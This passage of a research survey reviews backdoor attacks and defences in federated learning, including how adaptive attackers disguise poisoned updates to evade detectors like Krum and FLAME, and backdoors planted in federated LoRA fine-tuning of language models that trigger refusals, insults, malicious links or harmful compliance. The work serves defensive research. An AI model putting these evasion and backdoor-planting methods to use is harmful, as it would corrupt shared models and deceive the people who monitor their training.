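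A false alarm does little harm when the rejected client's data resemble other clients' data, because those clients supply the same information. FLAME rejected 39.3% of honest updates in attack-free FEMNIST rounds, yet its accuracy was only about two points below FedAvg's. A false alarm does more harm when the client's data are unusual. Rieger and colleagues give the example of a keyboard user who writes about a topic that nobody else mentions. An outlier filter tends to reject this user's updates, so the shared model never learns the topic's words and its suggestions for that user stay poor.

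This harm barely changes average accuracy. If 5% of clients have unusual data and the filter makes the model 20 points less accurate for them, overall accuracy falls by one point. To measure the harm, a study would have to report how often the filter rejects each honest client and how well the final model works on that client's data.

### More attackers or a divided trigger

In BackFed, DBA was weaker than an ordinary patch, although many papers use it to test detectors and it has a reputation as the stronger and stealthier attack. Its undefended ASR on CIFAR-10 was 37.8%, compared with 58.2% for a fixed patch with the same number of pixels. Dao and colleagues attribute this to random sampling, whereas in the original DBA experiments all the attackers took part together. On FEMNIST, DBA's undefended ASR was only 0.2%, so a low ASR in that test is not evidence that a defence works.

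Lian and colleagues (November 2026) found a flaw in the comparison behind DBA's reputation. The original experiments compared four attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, to one attacker with the whole trigger, so the number of attackers differed as well as the trigger. Lian and colleagues added a third case, four attackers that all use the whole trigger, and compared the three cases in 875 training runs.

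Adding attackers raised the ASR in every run of every configuration measured. The average increase per configuration ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. Dividing the trigger among the same attackers had a much smaller effect, changing the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the whole-trigger and divided-trigger attacks were tuned equally. On CIFAR-10 with DBA's usual layout, four attackers using the whole trigger had an ASR 35.5 points higher than a single attacker at the end of the attack, and dividing the trigger lowered the ASR by 0.6 points.

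They also recreated DBA's original schedule, in which the attackers send enlarged updates one after another. After 100 clean rounds, the divided trigger's ASR was 8.5 points higher than a single attacker's, as the original paper would predict. But the ASR for four attackers with the whole trigger was 22.8 points higher than the single attacker's. One attacker sending four malicious updates came within 6.1 points of those four, so the number of malicious updates explains most of the advantage.

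Dividing the trigger helped the attack when the pieces were far apart. With one bar in each corner of the picture, the divided trigger's ASR on CIFAR-10 after 100 clean rounds was 16.6 points higher than the whole trigger's. With DBA's usual layout, which puts the four small bars close together in one corner, it was 9.6 points lower.

A single piece of the trigger could also activate the backdoor. In models trained on separate pieces, the best single piece typically achieved 86% of the whole trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. In 19 of 60 models, one piece alone activated the backdoor at least 80% of the time, and no model needed all four. A test that uses only the whole trigger can therefore miss a backdoor that is still active, and none of the 15 papers Lian and colleagues examined tested the pieces separately.

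Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger and trains the model to ignore it. After the server repaired the models this way, none of them stopped responding to the whole trigger while still responding to one of its pieces. The layout still made a difference. The repaired models had an attack success rate (ASR) of 58.4% when the pieces were in the corners, compared with 35.4% when the attackers had used the whole trigger.

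The study also recorded how many malicious updates each of three defences accepted. These are its CIFAR-10 results with four attackers among 100 clients and ten clients selected per round.

| Defence | Malicious updates admitted, whole trigger | Admitted, divided trigger | ASR, whole trigger | ASR, divided trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 5.2% | 3.6% | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| FLAME | 21.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
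| FLTrust | 63.5% | 58.2% | 20.6% | 6.6% |

Dividing the trigger did not help the attackers evade any of these defences. With the whole trigger, FLAME caught about 78% of malicious updates in the study by Lian and colleagues, compared with 11.5% for the fixed patch in BackFed. Both studies used CIFAR-10, the same type of network, the same sampling and the same Dirichlet parameter, but their attackers behaved differently. Lian and colleagues' attackers poisoned only five images per batch of 64 but trained for six passes over their data, three times as many as honest clients. The extra training probably moved the malicious models further from the rest and made them easier for FLAME to find.

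## Limits: imitation, computational hardness and hidden updates

In the BackFed tests, attackers do not know how the server combines updates. An attacker that does know can try to make its updates resemble those of honest clients. If doing so barely weakens the backdoor, detection becomes much harder.

### How closely a malicious update can match an honest one

Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, compared one honest and one malicious gradient for ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11.7 million weights. They found that the malicious gradient could reach a cosine similarity of 0.983 with the honest one while the backdoor's learning slowed by only 3.85%. The backdoor depended on a tiny fraction of the weights, with only 747 entries of the malicious gradient larger than 0.01 in absolute value.

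A similarity of 0.983 corresponds to an angle of 10.6 degrees. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found honest updates to be nearly at right angles to each other, so a server that required a similarity above 0.983 between clients would reject almost every client. Any lower threshold would let this gradient through. Choosing a different reference doesn't help much, because the malicious and honest gradients' angles to any other vector differ by at most 10.6 degrees. The server could detect the difference only if honest clients' angles to that vector varied by much less.

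Wang and colleagues attribute the ease of imitation to flat loss landscapes, in which many changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Suppose the honest gradient has length at most $\gamma$, and the attacker's loss has a slope of at most $\gamma'$ in the directions the backdoor does not need. Matching the honest gradient in those directions then raises the attacker's loss by at most $\gamma\gamma'$. If $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ are both 0.1, the increase is at most 0.01. Flat landscapes also make networks such as ResNet easier to train, so the server's operator has little reason to avoid them.

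This experiment covered one pair of gradients at one point in training, and Wang and colleagues did not test the disguised gradient against a detector. The attacker would also need to know fairly well what an honest update looks like.

Their own defence checks each weight separately, so close agreement on millions of weights does not make up for a few suspicious ones. Like RLR, it counts how many clients' updates would raise or lower each weight. RLR reverses the average update where the counts are close. This defence sets it to zero instead, because a reversal can help the attacker. For example, if the attacker wants to lower a weight by 0.1 but the average update would raise it by 0.5, RLR lowers it by 0.5. The server uses the trimmed mean for the remaining weights.

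When a fifth of the clients were malicious and the trigger was rare images, this rule cut the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 71.7% to 0.1% and barely changed main-task accuracy. The ASR was 45.0% with RLR and 57.4% with FLTrust. Neither part of the rule was enough alone, since the ASR was 65.5% with only the vote and 51.2% with only the trimmed mean. The full rule did worse at classifying the sentiment of tweets, where the ASR fell only from 44.0% to 29.6%.

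### Whether hiding one signal disturbs another

Defenders often respond to imitation by monitoring many signals, because an attacker that suppresses one may disturb another. For example, an update might match honest ones in direction but divide its changes among the layers in an unusual way. Monitoring more signals makes the attacker's task harder, but suppressing one signal does not necessarily disturb another. Honest updates usually pass all the tests, so an update that is close enough to an honest one will pass them too. How much the extra signals help depends on how strong a backdoor such an update can carry.

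Fenaux and colleagues tested defences against an attacker that knows the server's rule, its settings and every honest update in the round before sending its own. Real attackers will seldom know this much, but a defence that withstands this attacker should also withstand weaker ones. The adaptive attacker that Subramanian and colleagues used against FedMAST did not see the current honest updates.

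With 20 clients training on CIFAR-10, one attacker defeated Krum, which judges updates by distance alone, with an ASR of 97.3%. Defeating the detector of Huang and colleagues, which combines two distances with cosine similarity, took four attackers, who achieved an ASR of 98.9%. This gives some support to the argument for using many signals, although the two detectors also differ in other ways, and four of 20 clients is still a minority. Fenaux and colleagues expect MESAS, a detector with many more measures, to fail in the same way, but its code is not public and they did not test it. They also designed but did not run attacks on AlignIns and MASA, so their claim that these detectors would fail is a prediction.

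### Combining a filter with a repair

Filters and robust aggregation work best against large deviations, while fine-tuning on clean data works best against weak backdoors, so *Hammer and Anvil* proposes fine-tuning the model after filtering. Let $\delta_1$ be the deviation above which the filter stops every backdoor and $\delta_2$ the deviation below which fine-tuning removes every backdoor. An attacker can succeed only with a deviation between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$, which is impossible if $\delta_2\ge\delta_1$.

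Fenaux and colleagues combined six defences with fine-tuning on 2,000 clean pictures. Fine-tuning alone failed against a single attacker. The table gives the number of attackers, out of 20, needed to defeat each defence, and the results for the combination. The median of means averages client updates within random groups and takes the median of those averages.

| First defence | Attackers needed, alone | Attackers needed, with repair | ASR with repair | Main-task accuracy with repair |
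|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Huang and colleagues' detector | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

Three combinations withstood eight attackers, the most that Fenaux and colleagues tried. They call these combinations "undefeated", but they appear to count a defence as defeated only when the ASR exceeds 50%. By that threshold, a defence with an ASR of 35.5% would be undefeated even though the trigger works more than a third of the time. Non-adaptive attacks mostly had an ASR of 3–4% against the same combinations, so the adaptive attacker planted a partial backdoor. Main-task accuracy was also 5–10 points lower with the three combinations than without a defence. On unevenly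 split CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, the combinations again withstood eight attackers, with ASRs of 12–38%.

These results are good evidence that a filter and a repair can cover some of each other's weaknesses, but Fenaux and colleagues only conjecture that the gap has closed. They argue that an attack on the filter is also the best attack on the combination, but they assume without proof that the attack on the filter is optimal. The theory also describes an attack by its deviation in a single round, while a backdoor can build up over many rounds.

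### Adversarial examples imply backdoors

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) proves two results about how hard it is to rule out backdoors. The first connects backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies them.

The theorem concerns a fully connected network whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged (ReLU units). Each layer's weight matrix has norm at most 1. Let $D$ be a set of ordinary examples that the network classifies correctly, and $D_{\text{edge}}$ a set of rare inputs with labels chosen by the attacker. The theorem has two conditions:

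- For every input in $D_{\text{edge}}$, some change of length less than $\varepsilon$ makes the network give the attacker's label.
- At some layer $l$, the vectors of unit outputs for all the examples in both sets are linearly independent. This is the rank condition.

There is then a different weight matrix $W_l'$ for which the network gives the attacker's labels on $D_{\text{edge}}$ and still classifies $D$ correctly, with

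$$\lVert W_l-W_l'\rVert\le\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho_l},$$

where $\rho_l$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are those output vectors. In the proof, the new matrix has to give the old results for the ordinary examples. For each rare input, it has to give the result that the input's adversarial version would have produced. These requirements are linear equations, and the rank condition guarantees a solution. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\rho_l=2$ and there are 100 rare inputs, the change in the matrix has a norm of at most 0.5.

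The rank condition limits how many examples the theorem can cover. A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 linearly independent output vectors, so the theorem covers at most 512 examples in total, far fewer than most training sets contain.

The theorem also uses "exists" in a weak sense, since a backdoor exists if some other set of weights would misbehave in the chosen way, even if nobody has attacked the model. The theorem doesn't show that a malicious client can move the shared model to those weights, or how its updates would compare with honest ones. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues conclude that backdoors are no easier to defend against than adversarial examples. Their conclusion applies to a defence that must guarantee there are no such weights, whereas a server that filters updates only has to keep the model from reaching them.

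### Checking a whole network is NP-hard

The second result is about checking a finished model. Given a ReLU network $f$ and a function $g$ that gives the correct answers, it is NP-hard to decide whether $f(x)=g(x)$ for every $x$ in $[0,1]^n$. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form can be satisfied by some assignment of true and false values. It quickly turns any such formula into a network that disagrees with $g$ somewhere exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A fast method for checking every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

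NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so the networks that federated learning produces may be much easier to check. The task is also stricter than backdoor detection. One ordinary mistake makes $f$ differ from $g$, so a model with 99% accuracy fails the test even if it has no backdoor. A backdoor detector can tolerate such mistakes and doesn't have to be perfect itself. Most importantly, the theorem applies to a server that has only the finished model, whereas a server that monitors training sees the updates that produced it. The theorem is therefore compatible with tests in which detectors caught most malicious updates.

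*Attack of the Tails* also argues that no gradient-based technique is likely to find certain backdoors. This refers to searching a finished model for inputs that trigger the backdoor, not to inspecting clients' updates. In the proof, the model and the correct function differ only in a tiny region of inputs, and both are flat elsewhere, so a search from a random starting point has no slope to follow. (The printed proof makes the region too large. It includes every input whose coordinates average at least 0.5, which is half of all inputs. Raising the cutoff to 0.75 would repair the argument.)

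### Limiting influence without finding a culprit

A server can also guarantee that attackers have limited influence without identifying them. In the method that Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, introduced, the server averages all the updates, shrinks the whole model if its weights exceed a set norm, and adds random noise before the next round. After the final round, it makes $M$ noisy copies of the model, and the copies vote on each test input $x$:

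$$h_s(w;x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr_{W\sim\mathcal N(w,\sigma^2 I)}\big[h(W;x)=c\big].$$

Here $h(W;x)$ is the class that a model with weights $W$ predicts, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise.

The guarantee comes from comparing two training runs, one with the poisoned data and one with the clean data. Noise makes the two runs' possible models overlap, so a limited amount of poisoning can't change the result of a sufficiently one-sided vote. The server first allows for sampling error of

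$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2M}}$$

in each class's share of the vote, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error. With 1,000 copies and $\alpha=0.001$, this is 5.9 percentage points. A vote of 70% to 20% becomes at worst 64.1% to 25.9%, and the server can issue a certificate. A vote of 52% to 46% is too close, so the server abstains.

The certificate holds no matter how closely a malicious update resembles an honest one, but only for a particular test input and a limited amount of poisoning. That limit depends on the size of the trigger, the number of attackers and the share of their data that they poison. The analysis also assumes that all the attackers act together in a single round and behave honestly afterwards, so it does not cover repeated attacks. The certificate also does not help if the clean model already gives the attacker's answer, which can happen with optimised triggers.

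### How secure aggregation hides updates

CRFL acts only on the combined model, so the server never needs to see a single client's update. Most detectors do need to, so they conflict with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. Clients have good reason to want their updates hidden, because a server can sometimes reconstruct training data from them.

In a common form of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose clients A, B and C have one-number updates of 4, 1 and 3, and do all arithmetic modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. A and B share the mask 57, A and C share 82, and B and C share 35.

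| Client | Update | Masks | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +57 + 82 | 43 |
| B | 1 | −57 + 35 | 79 |
| C | 3 | −82 − 35 | 86 |

The server adds the three messages to get 208, which is 8 modulo 100, the correct sum. But it can't tell who contributed what. Updates of 0, 0 and 8 would produce the same three messages if the masks were 0, 43 and 79. Because the masks are random, the messages give the server no evidence for one set of updates over the other, so C could have contributed the whole change without the server noticing.

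A real protocol masks every weight in the same way, with a much larger modulus. The server never receives an unmasked update from any one client, so it can't measure the update's length, direction, layers or singular values, build up a record of the client's updates, or test the client's model. If a client drops out halfway, its masks no longer cancel, so protocols divide the secrets among the clients to let the others recover what is missing. As *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out, secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and does not stop clients from sending harmful updates.

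### Proofs about an update the server cannot see

A client can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement about the hidden update is true without revealing anything else. *RoFL* (2021) uses such proofs to limit either the largest change to any weight or the length of the whole update. For the length, the client proves that the sum of the squared changes is below a bound. One combined range proof covers all $\ell$ weights and contains

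$$2(\log_2 b+\log_2\ell)+4$$

group elements, the basic values of the cryptographic scheme, where $b$ is the number of bits in the permitted range. For about a million weights and an eight-bit range, this is only 50. Producing the proof is still expensive, because the client's work grows with the size of the model.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) compares several systems that combine secure aggregation with such checks. EIFFeL can check general conditions, but each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients. Armadillo and both versions of ACORN check the size of an update, as RoFL does by default.

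| System | Communication rounds per sum | If a client cheats |
|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 4 | finishes |
| RoFL | 6 | stops |
| ACORN-detect | 7 | stops |
| ACORN-robust | 9–13 with 1,000 clients | finishes |
| Armadillo | 3 | finishes |

The number of rounds matters because the server must wait for slow phones in each one. Armadillo computes a sum up to 8.9 times as fast as ACORN-robust, although each client does about 1.6 times as much computing. Its settings assume that at most 5% of clients are malicious and at most 5% drop out. Ma and colleagues note that deployed systems have consistently relied on one server, which rules out protocols that divide trust between two servers.

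Even a perfect proof of an update's length protects no better than norm clipping, so the small backdoored update (1, 0.3), whose length is about 1.044, would pass under any larger bound.

In principle, a client could also prove that the angle between its update and the shared model is within a given range, because it knows both. RoFL supports such conditions through general-purpose proofs, although complicated conditions add more overhead. Comparing clients with each other is harder because no client knows the others' updates. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier protocol that reveals only the distances between updates, which the server uses to run Multi-Krum. The paper warns that these distances might leak information.

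RLR may be easier to adapt because it needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of their signs. Clients could submit their updates and signs through secure aggregation, with proofs that each sign is valid.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) instead uses proofs to show the public that the server combining the updates correctly filtered them by cosine similarity, without revealing the updates or how many clients it rejected. The server presumably sees the updates itself, since it computes the similarities. The proofs would expose a dishonest server but do not make the filter better at detecting backdoors.

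### Trusted hardware, group sums and tests of the combined model

With trusted hardware, the server runs the detector inside a sealed part of a processor. The server's operator can't read the updates there and receives only the filtered average. Any of the detectors could in principle run this way, but clients have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the sealed part has to be large and fast enough to process every update. The detector would still make the same mistakes it makes on visible updates.

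FedGT lets the server see the summed updates of small, overlapping groups of clients. The server tests each group's combined model for signs of an attack and works out which clients could have caused the results. In an example from the paper, one group contains clients 1, 2 and 4 and the other contains clients 2, 3 and 5. If only the first group tests positive, clients 2, 3 and 5 are cleared, and clients 1 and 4 remain suspects.

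The groups must be chosen so that their overlaps don't reveal any single client's update. If the server knew the sum for clients 1 and 2 and the sum for clients 1, 2 and 3, it could subtract the first from the second to get client 3's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that FedGT gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients whose combined update the server can isolate by adding and subtracting group sums. In the five-client example, $r$ is 3. Smaller groups make attackers easier to find but give honest clients less privacy.

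FedGT fails when every group contains an attacker, because every test is then positive and it flags all the clients. In the example, client 2 alone could cause this. FedGT also needs a group test that responds to backdoors. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 15 clients, FedGT greatly reduced the success of an attack that mislabelled one class. Unlike a backdoor, that attack had no trigger, so it should be visible in the model's ordinary errors. Averaging also weakens the evidence. If one of three clients sends (1, 0.3) and the others send (1, 0), the group average is (1, 0.1).

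The server can also test the combined model, which it always sees. It can search the model for a trigger, fine-tune it on clean data or apply the clipping and noise from CRFL. These methods don't need individual updates, but they can't identify a malicious client, so the server can't expel it. The evidence in a single round may also be very faint. If 100 honest updates of length 1 are all at right angles, their average has a length of 0.1. If the backdoor part of an attacker's update has a length of 0.3, it contributes about 0.003 to the average, or 3% of the average's length.

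### Training without a server

In decentralised learning there is no server, and each participant, or peer, exchanges models directly with a few neighbours. After training on its own data, peer $i$ combines its model $w_i$ with those of its neighbours $\mathcal N_i$:

$$w_i\leftarrow\alpha\,w_i+(1-\alpha)\,\operatorname{Agg}\big(\{w_j:j\in\mathcal N_i\}\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight it gives to its own model and $\operatorname{Agg}$ is its rule for combining the others. Each peer can inspect its neighbours' models but has far fewer of them to compare than a server would.

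*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested 13 defences in this setting. By default, there were 20 peers, each with ten neighbours, and 15% were malicious. The paper reports the highest ASR of any honest peer, which is stricter than an average. In a test on recognising activities from phone sensors, Multi-Krum, FLAME and SPP kept the ASR at about 16–21% with a central server. Without one, all three did worse, and SPP's ASR rose to nearly 100%.

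Attackers outnumbering honest neighbours can't fully explain this, because the default network has only three malicious peers, so at most three of an honest peer's ten neighbours are malicious. Bouchiha and colleagues give two other reasons. A handful of models is too few to recognise an unusual one reliably. The backdoor also spreads into honest peers' own models, which many defences use as a reference, and malicious models then look normal.

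The results depended heavily on the attack. Neurotoxin reached an ASR of at least 50% in 11 of 52 combinations of defence, dataset and data split, compared with 18 for A3FL and 40 for IBA. IBA's ASR on CIFAR-10 was at least 67.7% against every defence, though some of this is probably due to the optimised trigger's effect on clean models. Six defences held IBA to 10% or less when the traffic-sign data was split evenly. Only three kept it below 50% when the split was uneven, although Bouchiha and colleagues count two.

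The backdoor's success also depends on how the peers are connected. In the phone-sensor test without a defence, Neurotoxin's ASR peaked at 65.3% among 50 peers with ten neighbours each, but at 97.8% in a ring, where each peer has two neighbours and a single malicious one supplies half of what an honest peer receives. Only two defences suppressed the backdoor in all six networks tested, and this was one of the easier combinations of task and attack.

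One advantage of decentralised learning is that several neighbours receive the same malicious model and can compare what they find. *Your Neighbors Know* introduces ARGUS, a detector in which each peer tries to reconstruct a trigger from every model it receives, using a method adapted from DeTrigger. An honest neighbour whose data come mostly from one class can cause a false alarm, because its model favours that class. But the "triggers" that different peers reconstruct from an honest model tend to look random and dissimilar, while those from a backdoored model tend to resemble each other. A peer therefore rejects a suspicious model only if enough of the sender's other neighbours report a similar pattern. It eventually expels a neighbour whose models it keeps rejecting.

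ARGUS reduced the ASR from over 70% to below 7% on three image datasets, and main-task accuracy stayed within five percentage points of a defence that knew who the attackers were. ARGUS must require enough confirmations that attackers can't frame an honest peer by confirming a false alarm, but every peer needs more honest neighbours than that number, and sparse networks may not provide them. ARGUS is also designed mainly for triggers that cover a small patch of the image, so its low ASRs do not show that it would stop IBA, which alters the whole image.

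## Federated fine-tuning of language models

Unlike the image classifiers in most of these tests, a language model with seven billion weights is too large for every client to retrain and send whole. Clients therefore usually fine-tune it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of extra weights called an adapter.

### What the clients send

For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, LoRA uses

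$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter. The rank $r$ is small, typically between 4 and 32. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, a square attention matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 numbers, which is 0.4% as many. The clients send only these, and the server averages them.

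A LoRA adapter for the whole model is still large. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains 3.4 million parameters per client, and *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains 16.8 million, more than ResNet-18 has in total. Even with LoRA, therefore, the server still has the difficulty of comparing updates with millions of coordinates.

LoRA removes some signals that detectors use. The output layer normally stays frozen, so detectors that read the last layer class by class, such as DeepSight, have nothing to inspect. LoRA's two matrices are also not unique: doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ leaves the model unchanged, so comparing clients' matrices directly can show differences that have no effect on behaviour. If the server averages $B$ and $A$ separately, the change it applies is not quite the average of the changes it inspected. For example, if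 one client has $B=A=1$ and another has $B=A=3$, the average of their products is 5, but the product of their averages is 2 × 2 = 4.

The starting point matters too. Training usually begins with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. If $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix $W$, the gradients for the two factors are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,GA^{\mathsf T},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\mathsf T}G.$$

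While $B$ is zero, the second gradient is zero for every example, clean or poisoned, so early in training almost all the evidence of poisoning is in $B$.

### Backdoors in text

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) describes a typical backdoor, in which the model answers a question about digital technology in classrooms but refuses when the same question contains the word "BadMagic". Other attackers make the model insult the user, add a malicious link to its answer or comply with a harmful request. The trigger can also be a sentence, several words that must all appear, or a style such as biblical prose. Refusals are particularly easy to overlook because a model without a backdoor also refuses some requests.

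Attacks meant to unlock harmful answers with a trigger often work without it, so they aren't true backdoors. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests with plain averaging, Llama 2 complied with 48% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 44% of those that didn't. The attack had mainly weakened the model's safety training, which an ordinary safety test would reveal.

### A probe trained in advance

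Safe-FedLLM deals with this broader kind of damage. Its malicious clients train on harmful questions and answers with no trigger. Before federated training starts, the server simulates honest and malicious clients and trains a classifier, or probe, on their labelled updates. The probe takes the change in the first layer's $B$ matrices, scales it to length 1 to give $\tilde x$, and computes

$$s=\sigma(a^{\mathsf T}\tilde x+c),$$

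where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and training sets $a$ and $c$. A score of 0.8 or more counts as malicious.

Tao and colleagues use the probe in three ways. The step-level version checks the adapter after each of a client's ten local training steps and weights the client by the share of checks that find it harmless, giving older checks less weight. The client-level version scores only the finished update and averages the scores over rounds. The shadow-level version has each client train a second adapter, which the server uses only for the probe. If the probe flags a share $\rho$ of that adapter's steps, the client's weight is $(1-\rho)^7$, so one flagged step in ten roughly halves the weight and three in ten reduce it to about 8%.

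The main test used Llama 3.1 with ten clients, three of them malicious, and three of the ten took part in each round. The table gives results for one pair of datasets. The safety score comes from a pattern-matching check on the model's answers to harmful requests.

| Defence | Safety score | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.8% | – | – |
| FedAvg | 51.7% | – | – |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2% | – | – |
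| Step-level probe | 88.9% | 98% | 4.75% |
| Client-level probe | 84.4% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Shadow-level probe | 91.9% | 100% | 0% |

In all the tests on Llama, across dataset pairs and proportions of attackers, the shadow version had a recall of at least 99.35% and a false positive rate of at most 0.57%. The versions that need less computation were less reliable. On Qwen2.5, with the same datasets, they scored about 70% for safety, compared with 77.9% for FLAME and 97.9% for the shadow version.

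The lower-overhead versions become less reliable because honest updates change as the shared model changes, while the probe stays the same. Tao and colleagues therefore fix each client's weight after round 20, so a client that turned malicious later would keep its good rating. The shadow adapter avoids this drift, but the client trains it, and the server cannot independently check that the client used the same data for both adapters. The probe also needs the same random starting adapter that was used in its training, and a different base model needs a new probe.

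Tao and colleagues report no test on a kind of attack left out of the probe's training, so it is unknown how well the probe would detect an unfamiliar one. Its training examples came from the same datasets as the test attacks, though not the same samples, so it may partly have learned to tell one dataset's style from another's. A client that adds a trigger to some of its ordinary data would probably send an update much closer to an honest client's.

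A similar detector failed against one kind of attacker when it was retested. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on 20 statistics of each finished adapter's singular values. It had 100% accuracy on unseen adapters for three model families. Biswas and colleagues then used the true labels to fit it to adapters from training without a server. It perfectly separated honest participants from an attacker that ignored its neighbours' adapters, but it had learned to recognise a participant that didn't merge those adapters into its own. When the attacker merged them, as honest participants do, the classifier caught it in none of 22 cases, although the backdoor always worked.

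### Looking for clients that agree

FedGraph needs no labelled attacks. Chen and colleagues assume, much as FoolsGold does, that honest clients' updates scatter while attackers with a shared goal send similar ones. The server draws a graph with one node per client and connects two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers:

$$f_i=\left(|\mathcal N(i)|,\ \ \sum_{s\ne i\ne t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(i)}{\sigma_{st}},\ \ \frac{1}{\sum_j d(i,j)}\right).$$

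The first is the client's number of neighbours. The second, betweenness, measures how often the client lies on a shortest path between two others. Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(i)$ is the number of those that pass through $i$. The third, closeness, is higher when the distances $d(i,j)$ to other clients are shorter.

The server clusters these descriptions with HDBSCAN, which FLAME also uses, and accepts only a group that contains more than half of the clients. It gives outliers no weight and weights the others in proportion to how strongly they belong to the group.

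FedGraph requires most honest clients to have similar positions in the graph and attackers to have different ones, but honest clients don't have to differ from one another. It can separate the groups in two of Chen and colleagues' examples. In one, the four attackers have three neighbours each and the six honest clients have none. In the other, the honest clients all resemble each other and have five neighbours each.

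The experiments used ten clients, usually with four attackers that poisoned half their data. When the attackers tried to make Llama 2 insult users, FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates and rejected 2.3% of honest ones, averaged over five kinds of trigger. FLAME caught between 7.5% and 31% of malicious updates and rejected 40–61% of honest ones. The attack success rate was 44–92% with plain averaging and zero with FedGraph.

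The paper's abstract reports that FedGraph keeps the ASR consistently below 10%, but several results are higher, including 15% and 18% for two refusal backdoors on Llama 2. The ASR was 29–50% for backdoors meant to make the model misclassify a sentence's sentiment, but the models gave the attacker's chosen answer about as often without the trigger, so the trigger had little effect.

The quality of the models is a bigger concern. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 353 with FedGraph and 255,749 with FedAvg. Guessing at random among the 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) that Llama 2 can predict would give 32,000. Either the FedAvg model was worse than random guessing or the measurement went wrong, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well FedGraph preserves a useful model.

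A lone attacker is hard for FedGraph to detect. If the honest clients scatter, neither they nor the attacker have neighbours, so all ten descriptions are identical. In tests with one attacker, recall was 30–40% and the false positive rate was 8–14%, so fewer than a quarter of the flags were correct. A single attacker's backdoor was also weak, with an ASR of zero for three of the five triggers even without a defence. The highest ASR was 37%, which FedGraph cut to 1%. But with three attackers and a trigger that stated the current year, recall was 16.7% and the ASR was 34%, slightly higher than with plain averaging.

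Average recall was higher when all honest clients had similar data, at 91.8% on evenly split data compared with 85.3% on the most uneven split. However, the splits varied the length of each client's texts, so the clients may not have differed much in subject matter.

A few honest clients that resemble each other are a harder case. Suppose three hospitals in one chain use the same templates, seven other hospitals have little in common, and none of the ten is malicious. Each hospital in the chain would have two neighbours, and the other seven would have none. FedGraph would accept the seven as the majority and probably exclude the chain. Chen and colleagues did not test such a group.

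### Poisoned examples at honest clients

Organisations often fine-tune on conversations with users or on data from the internet, and outsiders can slip poisoned examples into both. The clients then spread a backdoor without knowing it. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) poisoned 10% of the data across ten honest clients and measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 93–99.5%. Poisoning only 2% still produced an ASR above 70%.

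In the two-weight example, a lone attacker among ten clients moved the average to (1, 0.03). The server struggles when all ten clients send (1, 0.03) instead, because the average is the same but each update turns by only 1.7 degrees and none differs from the rest. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Krum and FreqFed (a filter that clusters updates by their low-frequency components) kept the ASR near zero when fewer than half the clients held poisoned data, but both failed when more than half did.

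They also measured how much of the combined update pointed in the backdoor's direction. This share rose quickly, peaked and then faded as the model learned the backdoor, as in Bilgin's image experiments. A server couldn't use this measurement to detect backdoors, because they estimated the direction by comparing clients already known to have poisoned data with clean ones.

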